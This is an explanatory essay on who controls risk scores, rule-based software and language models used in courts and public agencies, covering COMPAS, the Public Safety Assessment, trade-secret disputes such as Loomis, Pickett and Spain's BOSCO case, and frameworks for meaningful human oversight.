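# Who controls AI in courts and public agencies: private suppliers and human oversight

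## The systems in use, the people behind them, and what control means

Courts and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who goes free before trial and who receives a benefit, and to help work out what a large file of evidence contains. The public body that makes the decision under law, whether a court, a department or a police force, often relies on a supplier, meaning a company or other outside organisation that builds, adapts or hosts the system. In courts the output usually serves as decision support, which a judge considers before deciding. Some agencies use automated decisions, which software issues without anyone considering them first. The public body answers for the result in both cases, so it matters how well it can understand and change the software, and how well the person using the software can tell a good output from a bad one.

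### Three kinds of system

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or reoffend. The best-known family of such scores is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells to American courts and agencies. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's profile of the pretrial version, *COMPAS Pretrial Case Manager*, describes a 12-item tool that involves an interview, takes ten minutes of staff time and is priced by the number of users. The R Street Institute (2023), a Washington think tank, compared such tools but could give only the broad categories of information COMPAS uses (criminal history, substance use, family, work and education, living situation), because Equivant treats the specific factors as proprietary.

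The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) does a similar job, but its developer, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, gives it away. Researchers worked from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a programme that helps courts adopt the tool. They settled on nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear in court. Each factor carries published points, which software converts into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The software also adds a flag where, in APPR's description, the likelihood of an arrest for a new violent offence is elevated. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) tested it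 across New Mexico's judicial districts for the state's courts.

Neither tool is AI as most people now use the word. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that most risk instruments in use rely on older statistical methods. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and the developers seem to have rounded the results to whole numbers. Equivant provides little documentation for COMPAS, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Both tools predict moderately well. AUC measures the chance that a tool ranks someone who went on to miss court, for example, as higher risk than someone who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Studies of six pretrial tools, including these two, found values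 from 0.64 to 0.73.

Two more choices come between the score and any advice to the judge. First, someone has to pick the cut-offs, the scores at which the recommended treatment changes. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) classes scores of 1–4 on the failure-to-appear scale as low risk, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high. Defendants at 7 and 8 may differ very little but receive different labels. Lowering the high-risk cut-off to 7 would give that label to more people who would have come to court, while raising it would miss more people who would not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative, and it is hard to see how data alone could settle it. Second, someone has to decide which treatment to recommend for each label, such as release with reminders or release under supervision. Under the PSA, each jurisdiction makes this second choice in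 a table called a Release Conditions Matrix.

Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote in advance. For a benefit, programmers turn the statute into conditions (income below a certain amount, a certain number of children, residence in the municipality) and the program applies them to every claim. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) contrasts fixed rules with systems that learn from past cases. Its European examples include automated social assistance in the Swedish town of Trelleborg. Fixed rules give the same result for the same input and leave out whatever is particular about a case, so they suit decisions in which the law leaves the official no choice. German administrative procedure law permits full automation only for such decisions, and only with a specific legal basis.

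The weak point of rule-based systems is the translation from statute to code, where a programmer may quietly settle a question that the law left open. Someone must also rewrite the rules when the law changes. Systems that estimate from past data can handle such changes even less well. Mitrou and colleagues describe a public body that abandoned a pilot tool for housing benefit because the law changed too often for the tool to estimate applicants' income.

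The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot produce text, having learned from very large amounts of writing how to continue a passage plausibly. A court can use one to summarise statements or draft part of a ruling. Suppose a judge asks Copilot to summarise 200 pages of witness statements in two pages. The model can influence the judge through what the summary omits and how it words the rest, but it produces no score or cut-off to dispute. The same request may also produce a different text the next day. To check the summary against the statements, the judge would have to do much of the reading that the summary was meant to save.

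### One bail decision and the people with a hand in it

Bail is the clearest example of how many people shape one output. Suppose police in the United States arrest a man on a felony charge and book him into a county jail. A judge must decide whether to release him before trial and on what conditions, and the case papers include a risk score.

A developer decides which outcome to predict, which facts count and how much weight each one gets. It can make these decisions years before the arrest of a defendant the tool scores. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes how researchers built the COMPAS pretrial scale in 2009 and 2010 with data from Kent County, Michigan. They used "subject matter knowledge" to choose 38 variables from the full COMPAS data. The data had a known gap, since felonies that unsupervised defendants committed outside the county could go undetected.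 A developer can also revise its decisions later. CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026) announces that New York's Criminal Justice Agency updated the reappearance rates behind its eight-factor release score in March 2026.

The supplier provides the tool to the court. Equivant both develops and supplies COMPAS. The PSA is free, but APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids staff to calculate scores by hand, so every court that uses it needs software. In Texas, TechShare's *Public Safety Assessment* page offers the scoring as part of a program for magistrates. A supplier can change the screen, the price and the timing of updates. It may also test the tool. Equivant's *Research, IRR, Norming, and Validation Studies* advertises validation work on COMPAS and the PSA, which means checking their predictions against what happened. An agency that uses this service for COMPAS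 gets its evaluation of the tool from the company that sells it.

The purchasing agency, in this case the county's pretrial service, chooses the tool and can drop it. With COMPAS it also picks the norm group, the population against which the software ranks the defendant. Northpointe's *FAQ Document* leaves this to each agency "with guidance from Northpointe". The choice matters because the same answers could put the defendant at 6 when ranked against prison inmates and at 8 when ranked against people on community supervision.

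A county that adopts the PSA may not change the nine factors, their points or the scaling. It creates its own matrix, and APPR tells it to leave out both detention and money bail. The PSA and the local decision rules were already separate in January 2016, when McLean County, Illinois, adopted the PSA with a distinct Decision Making Framework, according to *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025).

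The state legislature writes the legal test for detention and can set requirements for the tools. California's Senate Bill 36 requires pretrial agencies to validate their tool at least once every three years and disclose specified information about it, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page. A legislature could go further and forbid scores, or permit only those with published weights. Such a law would probably come too late for this defendant, but it would help later ones.

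The judge always makes the final decision on release and can depart from the software's recommendation (an override), but she does not set the factors, weights or cut-offs behind it. She also has information that the software lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. They add that judges react to things that predict little, including a defendant's demeanour and the judges' own fatigue.

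The defendant can challenge the facts behind his score. If the report counts a missed court date that never happened, his lawyer can ask for a correction and a new score. The PSA's rules help him because they require the report to show the result for each factor. With COMPAS, he can dispute an answer but cannot work out how much it affected his score. An appeal court can reverse the order. It can also tell judges how they may use scores, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did for COMPAS at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). But it acts late, and only if somebody appeals.

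### Control, ownership, code and responsibility

Control over such a system, or controllability, is how far the public body responsible for a decision can understand, direct, correct and stop the AI behind it. A public body can easily have some of these abilities without the others. A county that uses the PSA can understand its tool completely but can hardly direct it. A county that uses COMPAS has some say over the ranking but cannot see the weights. Both counties can stop using their tools, at least formally.

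Outside organisations developed both tools and set the terms for their use, so the difference for a court lies in what those organisations publish and permit rather than in who owns the tools. Control also depends on more than access to code. A court can follow a PSA score without the code because the points table is public. Other tools are hard to interpret even with the code. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one machine-learning risk tool in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. It is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, so someone with all its code would still struggle to say why one prisoner scored high.

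Legal responsibility can fall on a person who had very little control. The bail judge answers for her order even if she could not have known how the score was produced. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They think it is unfair, and hard to enforce in court, to assign criminal responsibility to people who lacked the control it presupposes.

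### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but meant their account to cover automated decisions more widely.

Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would have been different if those reasons or facts had been different. An image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies almost without error failed this condition because it did so by detecting snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The relevant reasons may be those of the operator, a designer or a legislator. A system can satisfy the condition while serving a bad purpose, so control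 in this sense does not guarantee justice.

A judge may be free to depart from a score but unable to learn how the supplier made it. If the man missed an earlier hearing because he was in hospital, a score that counts absences will count that one. The judge can discount it, in which case she and the software together respond to the relevant reason. But the condition also requires this responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, and she cannot show that the score does not follow some equivalent of snow, such as how heavily police patrol the man's neighbourhood. Somebody with the weights and good outcome data could investigate that. Tracking may therefore hold in her courtroom without her being able to tell.

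The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and recognize that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. In the paper's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept the duty but overrate the machine, so nobody satisfies the condition.

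Courts can fall into the same pattern. A company statistician may know the error rates but regard release as the judge's decision, while the judge accepts the decision as hers but has never seen the error rates. If nobody else in the chain both understands the system and accepts responsibility for the decision, tracing fails. The condition requires an understanding of the system's capabilities and effects, which might not require access to the formula. A judge who had studied how often high scores proved correct among local defendants might meet it with the weights still secret. The two philosophers leave open how much understanding is enough, and people are likely to disagree about that.

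### The person who checks

Tracking and tracing describe a whole arrangement of people and machines. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus instead on the individual whose task is to catch the system's errors. They argue that this person is effective if and only if four conditions hold, which the table applies to the same judge.

| Condition | What it requires | The judge who may depart from a score but cannot learn how the supplier made it |
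|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | She has it, because her order settles the man's release |
| Epistemic access (access to knowledge) | Sufficient knowledge of the situation, the risks and the available remedies | Partial: she can notice a clash between score and file, but not a fault in the weights |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course and follow it through | Normally present; exhaustion weakens it |
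| Fitting intentions | A real wish to reduce the risks that the role exists to reduce | Depends on her, and on what an override costs her |

The requirement of causal power rules out what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The judge meets this requirement because her power to release is real. Knowledge is harder for her, though Sterz and colleagues require only that it be sufficient, not perfect. Whether she knows enough will vary from case to case. She can find the hospital visit in the file, but she has no way to see that a weight was badly chosen.

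The paper describes two effects that make her position worse. A high score works as an anchor, drawing her attention to whatever in the file agrees with it. And people who must justify every override may let a bad output stand because they can't think of a good explanation, which is likely when they can't see how the score was produced.

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, though Sterz and colleagues warn against carrying this over into law. A judge who lacks the knowledge is therefore both a weaker safeguard and less to blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a similar finding from an experiment on overseeing a drone. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. The finding concerns perceptions in a setting very different from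 a courtroom, but it gives some reason to expect that a purely nominal power to override would also weaken a judge's sense of responsibility.

### In, on and over the loop

Policy documents tend to describe the human's role in simpler terms. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, lists the terms in the European Union's ethics guidelines: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. A person in the loop has to act before an output takes effect, as the bail judge does. A person on the loop watches a system run by itself and can step in, like an official who monitors software as it pays or refuses claims. "Over the loop" is a looser term, close to human-in-command, for the people who decide whether to use the system, in which cases and with what cut-offs.

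*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) covers similar ground, dividing overseers by task. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers watch performance over many cases and redesign what works badly, and compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts. In this report, "human oversight" means a person's check on an individual output at the time of use, and "institutional oversight" means control over whether and how a system is used, through approval, testing, audit and public review.

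The judge with the unexplained score is in the loop by any definition, and she would still be in it if she signed after ten seconds. The label describes her place in the process, not her power or knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject it as a sufficient test, since a person may be in the loop merely to press a button when a light comes on. They also do not think a human decision immediately before each action is always necessary. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility but lack the agency to prevent harm. Yet European policy on criminal justice relies heavily on having a person in the loop. *The Use of AI in Criminal Justice*, by Karayigit and Çelikkaya, describes that policy as allowing AI to assist a judge but not to replace one. People over the loop are not necessarily better informed. The officials who bought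 COMPAS cannot see the weights either, although they can commission a study or end the contract.

### The argument that AI in public decisions is uncontrollable

The legal scholar Yulia Razmetaeva (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the end of justice*, argues that entrusting AI with justice in courts and public decision-making will probably make it uncontrollable. She would allow it in routine matters without a real dispute, such as a divorce that both parents want and in which neither makes a claim. Beyond that she is pessimistic, though she writes that she would like to be wrong. She discusses AI in general and sets aside differences between systems except where they matter for justice. That is a large assumption, because a nine-factor points table has little in common with a language model. Her argument consists of three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of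 the others.

One claim is that AI is too fast and handles too much for people to control. New systems go into use before anybody knows their long-term dangers, and Razmetaeva compares restraining them to harnessing a wild horse at full gallop. She adds, in a passage mostly about opacity, that people build algorithms precisely to process more than people can. Checking the work would then be impossible, or would use up the time that the software saved. The point about deployment holds only if public bodies can neither test a system before using it nor freeze a version that they have tested. The point about processing holds only if control means retracing the software's work on nearly the same scale. It fails if checking samples, or strictly limiting which cases the software handles, would be enough. Volume also matters more in some settings than in others. A bail judge sees defendants one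 at a time with or without a score, whereas a benefits agency may have thousands of claims in the system at once.

Razmetaeva argues that AI is too opaque for human oversight to be more than reassurance, a "sedative pill". She draws on Ben Green, who argued that oversight rules create false security and let vendors and agencies shift blame onto junior staff. Green's institutional remedy was to make agencies justify each system publicly, with evidence, before they adopt it. Razmetaeva expects this to create the same false security. Her conclusion follows from opacity only if overseers also cannot catch serious errors by comparing outputs with files or later events, and if no practicable explanation or test can make up for this. The reason a system is opaque also matters. If the reconstructions of COMPAS are right, it is simple but secret, and Equivant could remove most of the opacity by publishing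 the weights. A large language model would remain hard to explain even if its supplier published everything.

Razmetaeva's remaining claim is that AI "will inevitably remain less controllable" than the official bodies that administer justice, because companies own all or part of it and invoke trade secrets when anyone asks how it works. Sellers also gain from public disillusionment with human judges, so she expects dependence on the private market to deepen. Her claim holds only if private ownership itself deprives public bodies of the means of control, in a way that neither contracts nor legislation can undo. The PSA offers mixed evidence. The private philanthropy that developed it publishes everything a court needs to understand a score, but its terms forbid a county to change a single point. The claim is also comparative, and a system can be less controllable than a court without being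 uncontrollable. Her argument would show that AI is uncontrollable only if public bodies depended on their suppliers so heavily that they could no longer realistically leave them.

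## Secret software and the right to contest a decision

Much of Razmetaeva's case against private ownership concerns trade secrets, because they let a company refuse to explain software that a public body is using against someone. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 and American federal law both define a trade secret roughly as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A patent holder has to publish the invention in return for a limited monopoly, but the owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and keeps the protection until the secret gets out. One leak could end that protection for good, so a supplier has a commercial reason to turn away even an honest enquirer.

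### What a supplier can withhold

| What the supplier may hold back | What it is | The objection it would help a person make |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The instructions that programmers wrote | The program does something other than what the law requires |
| Weights | The numbers that set how much each fact counts | A fact counted for too much, or correcting it would have changed the result |
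| Training data | The past cases from which the developer derived the weights | The tool learned from people or places unlike this one |
| Validation results | Comparisons of earlier predictions with what happened | The tool is often wrong, or wrong more often about some groups |

A person contesting a decision also needs the inputs, the facts recorded about him, but suppliers have little reason to hide those. A bail defendant needs only the inputs to point out that he missed a hearing because he was in hospital. To show that the missed hearing pushed him over a cut-off, he needs the weight given to each input, or a new score calculated without the missed hearing. He could do little with the training data himself, but a statistician working for his lawyer might find that the data came from a very different county.

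The complaint against secret software has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person must be able to challenge the basis of a decision that a public body makes against him.
2. The basis of the decision is a supplier's secret.
3. He therefore cannot challenge it, and the decision is unfair.

To support the first premise, Razmetaeva compares the algorithm with a human judge, who may well be biased but can be asked what the decision was based on. This is a little generous to judges, who may not know what influenced them, but an appeal court can at least test the reasons they state, and few lawyers would reject the premise. Whether the second premise holds depends on the case, since a secret score may be the whole basis of a decision or a small part of it. The conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that a challenge requires the secret itself and that nobody can safely show it to the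 person making the challenge.

### When the score is one factor among several

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he was the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS charts that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

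In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check a score whose workings Northpointe kept secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his history, and that he could have corrected the answers or argued that other facts showed the score to be wrong.

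That deals with the inputs but not with the weights. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the difference in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after a parole board denied him parole. He could not show how much the error mattered because he did not know how much weight COMPAS gave the answer. The Wisconsin justices had the same problem when Loomis objected to the use of gender. He believed COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only ranked men against other men. The method was secret, so the court could not establish who was right, and it upheld the use of gender either way. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". The court had also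 refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

The second premise decided the case. The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices concluded that he had given it little or no weight. They held that a judge may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* described the ruling as affirming the use of COMPAS, which it did, within those limits.

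The court also required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
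- Northpointe developed it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

This solution has a problem. If the other reasons would have produced the same sentence, the score was harmless but also useless. If the score tipped a close case, it was part of the basis for the sentence, and the defendant could not examine it. A judge learns from the warnings to be careful, but not how far to discount a particular score.

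Researchers could still test COMPAS despite its secrecy, because anyone who has the scores and knows who was arrested again can measure a tool's errors without seeing its code. New York's criminal justice agency did this in 2012 and found COMPAS's predictive accuracy satisfactory. Two researchers who reviewed the evidence for California's prison system in 2007 could not recommend the tool, but a 2010 validation study there found it reliable for predicting general reoffending, though less so for violence. The news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for its corrections staff in 2012 and had still not completed a validation study four years later, although trade secrecy probably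 did not prevent one.

Outside testing helps a great deal in judging whether a tool deserves any weight. It helps an individual defendant much less, because he cannot tell from an error rate among thousands of people whether his own score contains a mistake. Testing also requires outcome data, which agencies, not defendants, usually hold.

### When nobody outside the company can check the result

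The premises fit the Houston teachers' case much better. The city's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and it used the ratings in decisions about dismissal. SAS kept the equations and code secret from the teachers and the district, which did not audit the scores. A teacher who found an error could not get just that error corrected. The district had told staff that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's ratings.

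In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The district had argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to reproduce their scores to the last decimal place. Smith answered that SAS calculated the scores to two decimal places, so an error of a hundredth of a point could turn a positive rating into a negative one. He rejected the separate claim that the system was too irrational to use. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

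Smith wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm and this denies people a fair procedure, the remedy is to strike down the agency's policy and leave the secret alone, so he did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets. On this view, a trade secret limits what the supplier must reveal but does not entitle the public body to act on results it cannot explain. This is a serious reply to the idea that private secrecy puts software beyond public control, but it works only if the agency can do without the product, as Houston could.

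A criminal court that wants to keep the evidence may prefer disclosure under a protective order, under which named experts can inspect the secret material but face punishment if they pass it on. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. The defence asked for the source code. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert read it on a screen and take handwritten notes, with $1 million in liability for any breach. It also argued that reading about 170,000 lines of code would take years and that published validation studies were the proper test of reliability.

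The appeal court ordered disclosure under a protective order, including design documents, bug reports and records of changes. The defence had to show a particularised need by explaining why the code mattered and exactly what its expert wanted to see. The judges had reason to doubt that validation studies were enough. A defence expert who obtained the code for an earlier DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, had found an undisclosed function that dropped some genetic data from the calculation. A federal court later reached a similar result over TrueAllele in *US v. Lafon Ellis*.

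Pickett and Loomis differ partly because one concerned evidence for trial and the other concerned sentencing. Prosecutors who want to use a new scientific method at trial must show that it is reliable, so the defence needs the means to challenge it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin declined to consider whether COMPAS would pass a comparable test because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. A defendant may therefore have a stronger claim to see software used at trial than at sentencing.

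A court can use a protective order to disclose secret software only to the few people who need to see it, so secrecy need not prevent a challenge. But someone has to pay an expert to examine the software, and a person disputing a small benefit is unlikely to have one. The public also learns nothing about a program that may affect thousands of others.

### An explanation in place of the formula

European data protection law begins with what the affected person can understand. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to an automated decision may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit inadequate. When the customer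 asked why, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step would meet this requirement, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might. Where a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not dictate in advance that trade secrets always take priority.

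Under this arrangement, the customer learns, for example, that one unpaid bill changed the outcome, and can dispute the bill. The court sees the confidential method and can check whether the explanation is true. In most individual disputes, this is probably more useful to the customer than seeing the formula.

The right applies only to automated decisions, so in court it would often not cover a score that a judge considers as one factor. Under the Court of Justice's earlier SCHUFA ruling, however, a score can count as the decision itself when the recipient draws strongly on it. An explanation of one result may also leave out a fault in the program that affects other people.

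### Secrecy without a private owner

The Spanish state owns BOSCO, the program that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Spain introduced the discount in 2009 for an estimated 5 million households, according to FSFE (2026), a group that campaigns for free software. After Spain tightened the rules, existing recipients had to reapply by the end of 2018. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO shows whether the applicant meets the requirements or that it could not complete the check. The company has to follow the result. BOSCO gives refused applicants no reasons, and they have no other way to learn them.

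In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the release of everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property. Civio received a functional analysis describing what the program did and test cases showing how it should respond to typical applicants. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts how the foundation reported in 2019, without having the code, that BOSCO was turning away people who qualified. In court it cited widows whom the program had wrongly refused. Outsiders could therefore find some errors without the code, but they could not know how many remained.

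The state defended its secrecy as firmly as any company, citing copyright and security, and two courts agreed. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) lists some of the dangers described in the government's technical report, including attackers reaching tax data and using the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, reversed those decisions in September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The judges accepted that the state held copyright in BOSCO but gave this little weight, because copyright exists mainly to reward creators and help them recover their investment, and the administration had written the program to carry out a legal duty. On security, they observed that disclosing any program's code carries some risk. If that risk were enough to justify secrecy, the right of access to public software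 would mean nothing in practice. Independent scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses early, and Spain had published the code of its Covid tracing app.

The court then decided that the functional description was not sufficient. Only someone who reads BOSCO's code can check exactly whether it follows the legal rules on eligibility. The judges noted that the GDPR's duty to explain an automated decision neither requires nor rules out handing over code. An explanation may be enough for applicants who want to know why BOSCO refused them, but Civio needed the code to check whether the program applied the law correctly to everyone. The judges thought this especially important because Spain had no independent authority supervising such programs.

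A public body can keep its software secret without any help from a supplier, as happened with BOSCO and with the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's own medical examiner had developed. Private ownership does not always lead to secrecy either, since the philanthropy behind the Public Safety Assessment publishes the tool's points table.

Ownership still affects how easily the public can overcome secrecy. The Spanish court's treatment of copyright depended partly on the state having made the program, and a company that had invested its own money would have a stronger case. Spain's transparency law also covers information that a public body holds, whether produced or acquired. Houston's school district had never received the EVAAS code, so the teachers could not have obtained it under a law of that kind. A public body can avoid this problem by making access to the code a condition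 of purchase.

Even a clear win may take a long time to have any effect. Civio's *Management Report 2025* records that the foundation still did not have the code at the end of that year, more than seven years after asking for it.

### Models that need no secrecy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these disputes by changing the software. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that governments should not use an opaque model where an interpretable one performs as well. She also distrusts using a second, simpler model to explain the first, because if the two always matched, the first would be unnecessary. One of her example models predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of earlier offences. It fits in a few lines and was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data.

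There is little sign that this reduces accuracy in predicting crime, although many writers assume it must. Karayigit and Çelikkaya, for instance, report that performance and explainability are inversely related across AI systems, which may be true in general. For predicting crime, however, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning beats older statistical methods. They suggest this is because complex models do best with rich material such as images or text, while a risk tool typically has only a few facts about age, record and employment. Justice Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

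For risk scores, Rudin's reply seems right, and a court that accepts a secret tool may gain nothing from the secrecy. The obstacle is commercial, because a company can hardly charge much for a rule that fits on a card. The reconstructions of COMPAS also suggest that a simple model can be a trade secret, so a public body has to insist on publication or build the tool itself. Publication would let the defendant calculate how much each fact raised his score, though he could still object that a factor such as age should not count at all.

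### What changes with a language model

None of these remedies fits a language model well. Several companies already publish their models' weights, but a large model has many billions of them, and no single weight represents a missed hearing or a late payment. Given enough time, an expert could read TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code and look for a function that discards data. If a language model leaves an alibi out of a summary of witness statements, there is no such line to find. The training data can show what the model learned from, but not why it omitted the alibi on that occasion.

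A language model is also difficult to compare with the law, as Civio wanted to do with BOSCO. BOSCO's instructions correspond to rules in a decree. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the prompt, the written instructions that the agency or supplier gives it. A court could order disclosure of the prompt, which might reveal something important, such as an instruction to keep summaries under a page. But the model may follow the prompt imperfectly, so the result may be unlawful even if the prompt is lawful.

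A model can easily produce an explanation of the kind that the EU Court of Justice requires, but its answer to why it left out the alibi may be plausible without describing how it produced the summary. A better method is to change one fact in the file and run the same request again. This test requires the exact version of the model and the original prompt, and it must be repeated many times because the output varies between runs. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the test is impossible, however much the supplier is willing to disclose.

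Rudin's proposal helps least here, because no model that can summarise 200 pages of testimony is simple enough for a person to read. A court that applied her principle strictly would have to give that task back to a person. If the court keeps the language model, the defendant's most useful evidence is the original file, the prompt and the summary the judge received. His lawyer can use these to show that the summary left out the alibi, even though nobody can explain why it did.

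## How suppliers' design choices become public rules

The designers of a risk tool decide what it predicts and how readily it classifies someone as high risk, and they often work for a supplier. A defendant who can read every weight in the tool may still think those choices were wrong. Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024), who studied how American cities buy AI, note that governments acquire most of their AI tools from outside suppliers. Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that an agency that buys such a tool also buys the policy decisions built into it, often without noticing.

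### The decisions inside a tool

A county may want to know who will commit a crime if released, but no dataset records every crime, so designers build many risk tools to predict arrests instead. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop. Mulligan and Bamberger cite research finding that police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same behaviour, so a tool can predict arrests accurately and still overstate how much crime black defendants will commit. A tool that predicted convictions, or only arrests for violence, could rank the same defendants differently.

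Designers also choose which facts count, and for whom. Wisconsin's highest court never established how COMPAS used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no record that the state had deliberated about this, and conclude that Wisconsin left the matter to the vendor.

Designers also make a choice when they assume that everyone behaves alike. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture relied on fraud-detection software that flagged food stamp purchases if they were large and made minutes apart, or if they came to whole dollars. The department barred several groceries that served mostly Muslim East African families from accepting food stamps. Many of these customers had no car, so they shopped in groups and bought weeks' worth of halal meat at once, ordering it by the dollar instead of the pound. A separate model for such communities might have prevented the bans.

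Even the choice of mathematical method builds in assumptions. Dozens of American police departments adopted PredPol, a product that uses a method borrowed from seismology to predict where crime will occur. The method assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake brings aftershocks. This may describe some burglaries quite well, but it is less plausible for every kind of crime. Victims also report crimes much less consistently than instruments record earthquakes.

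When a police force keeps the default setting on face-matching software, it also lets the supplier decide how to balance false matches against missed ones. Amazon's Rekognition reported a match at 80% confidence by default. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that, at this setting, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. Amazon's own guide recommended at least 99% for many police uses. The higher setting would miss more genuine matches, so whoever chooses the setting decides how many missed suspects are worth one false accusation.

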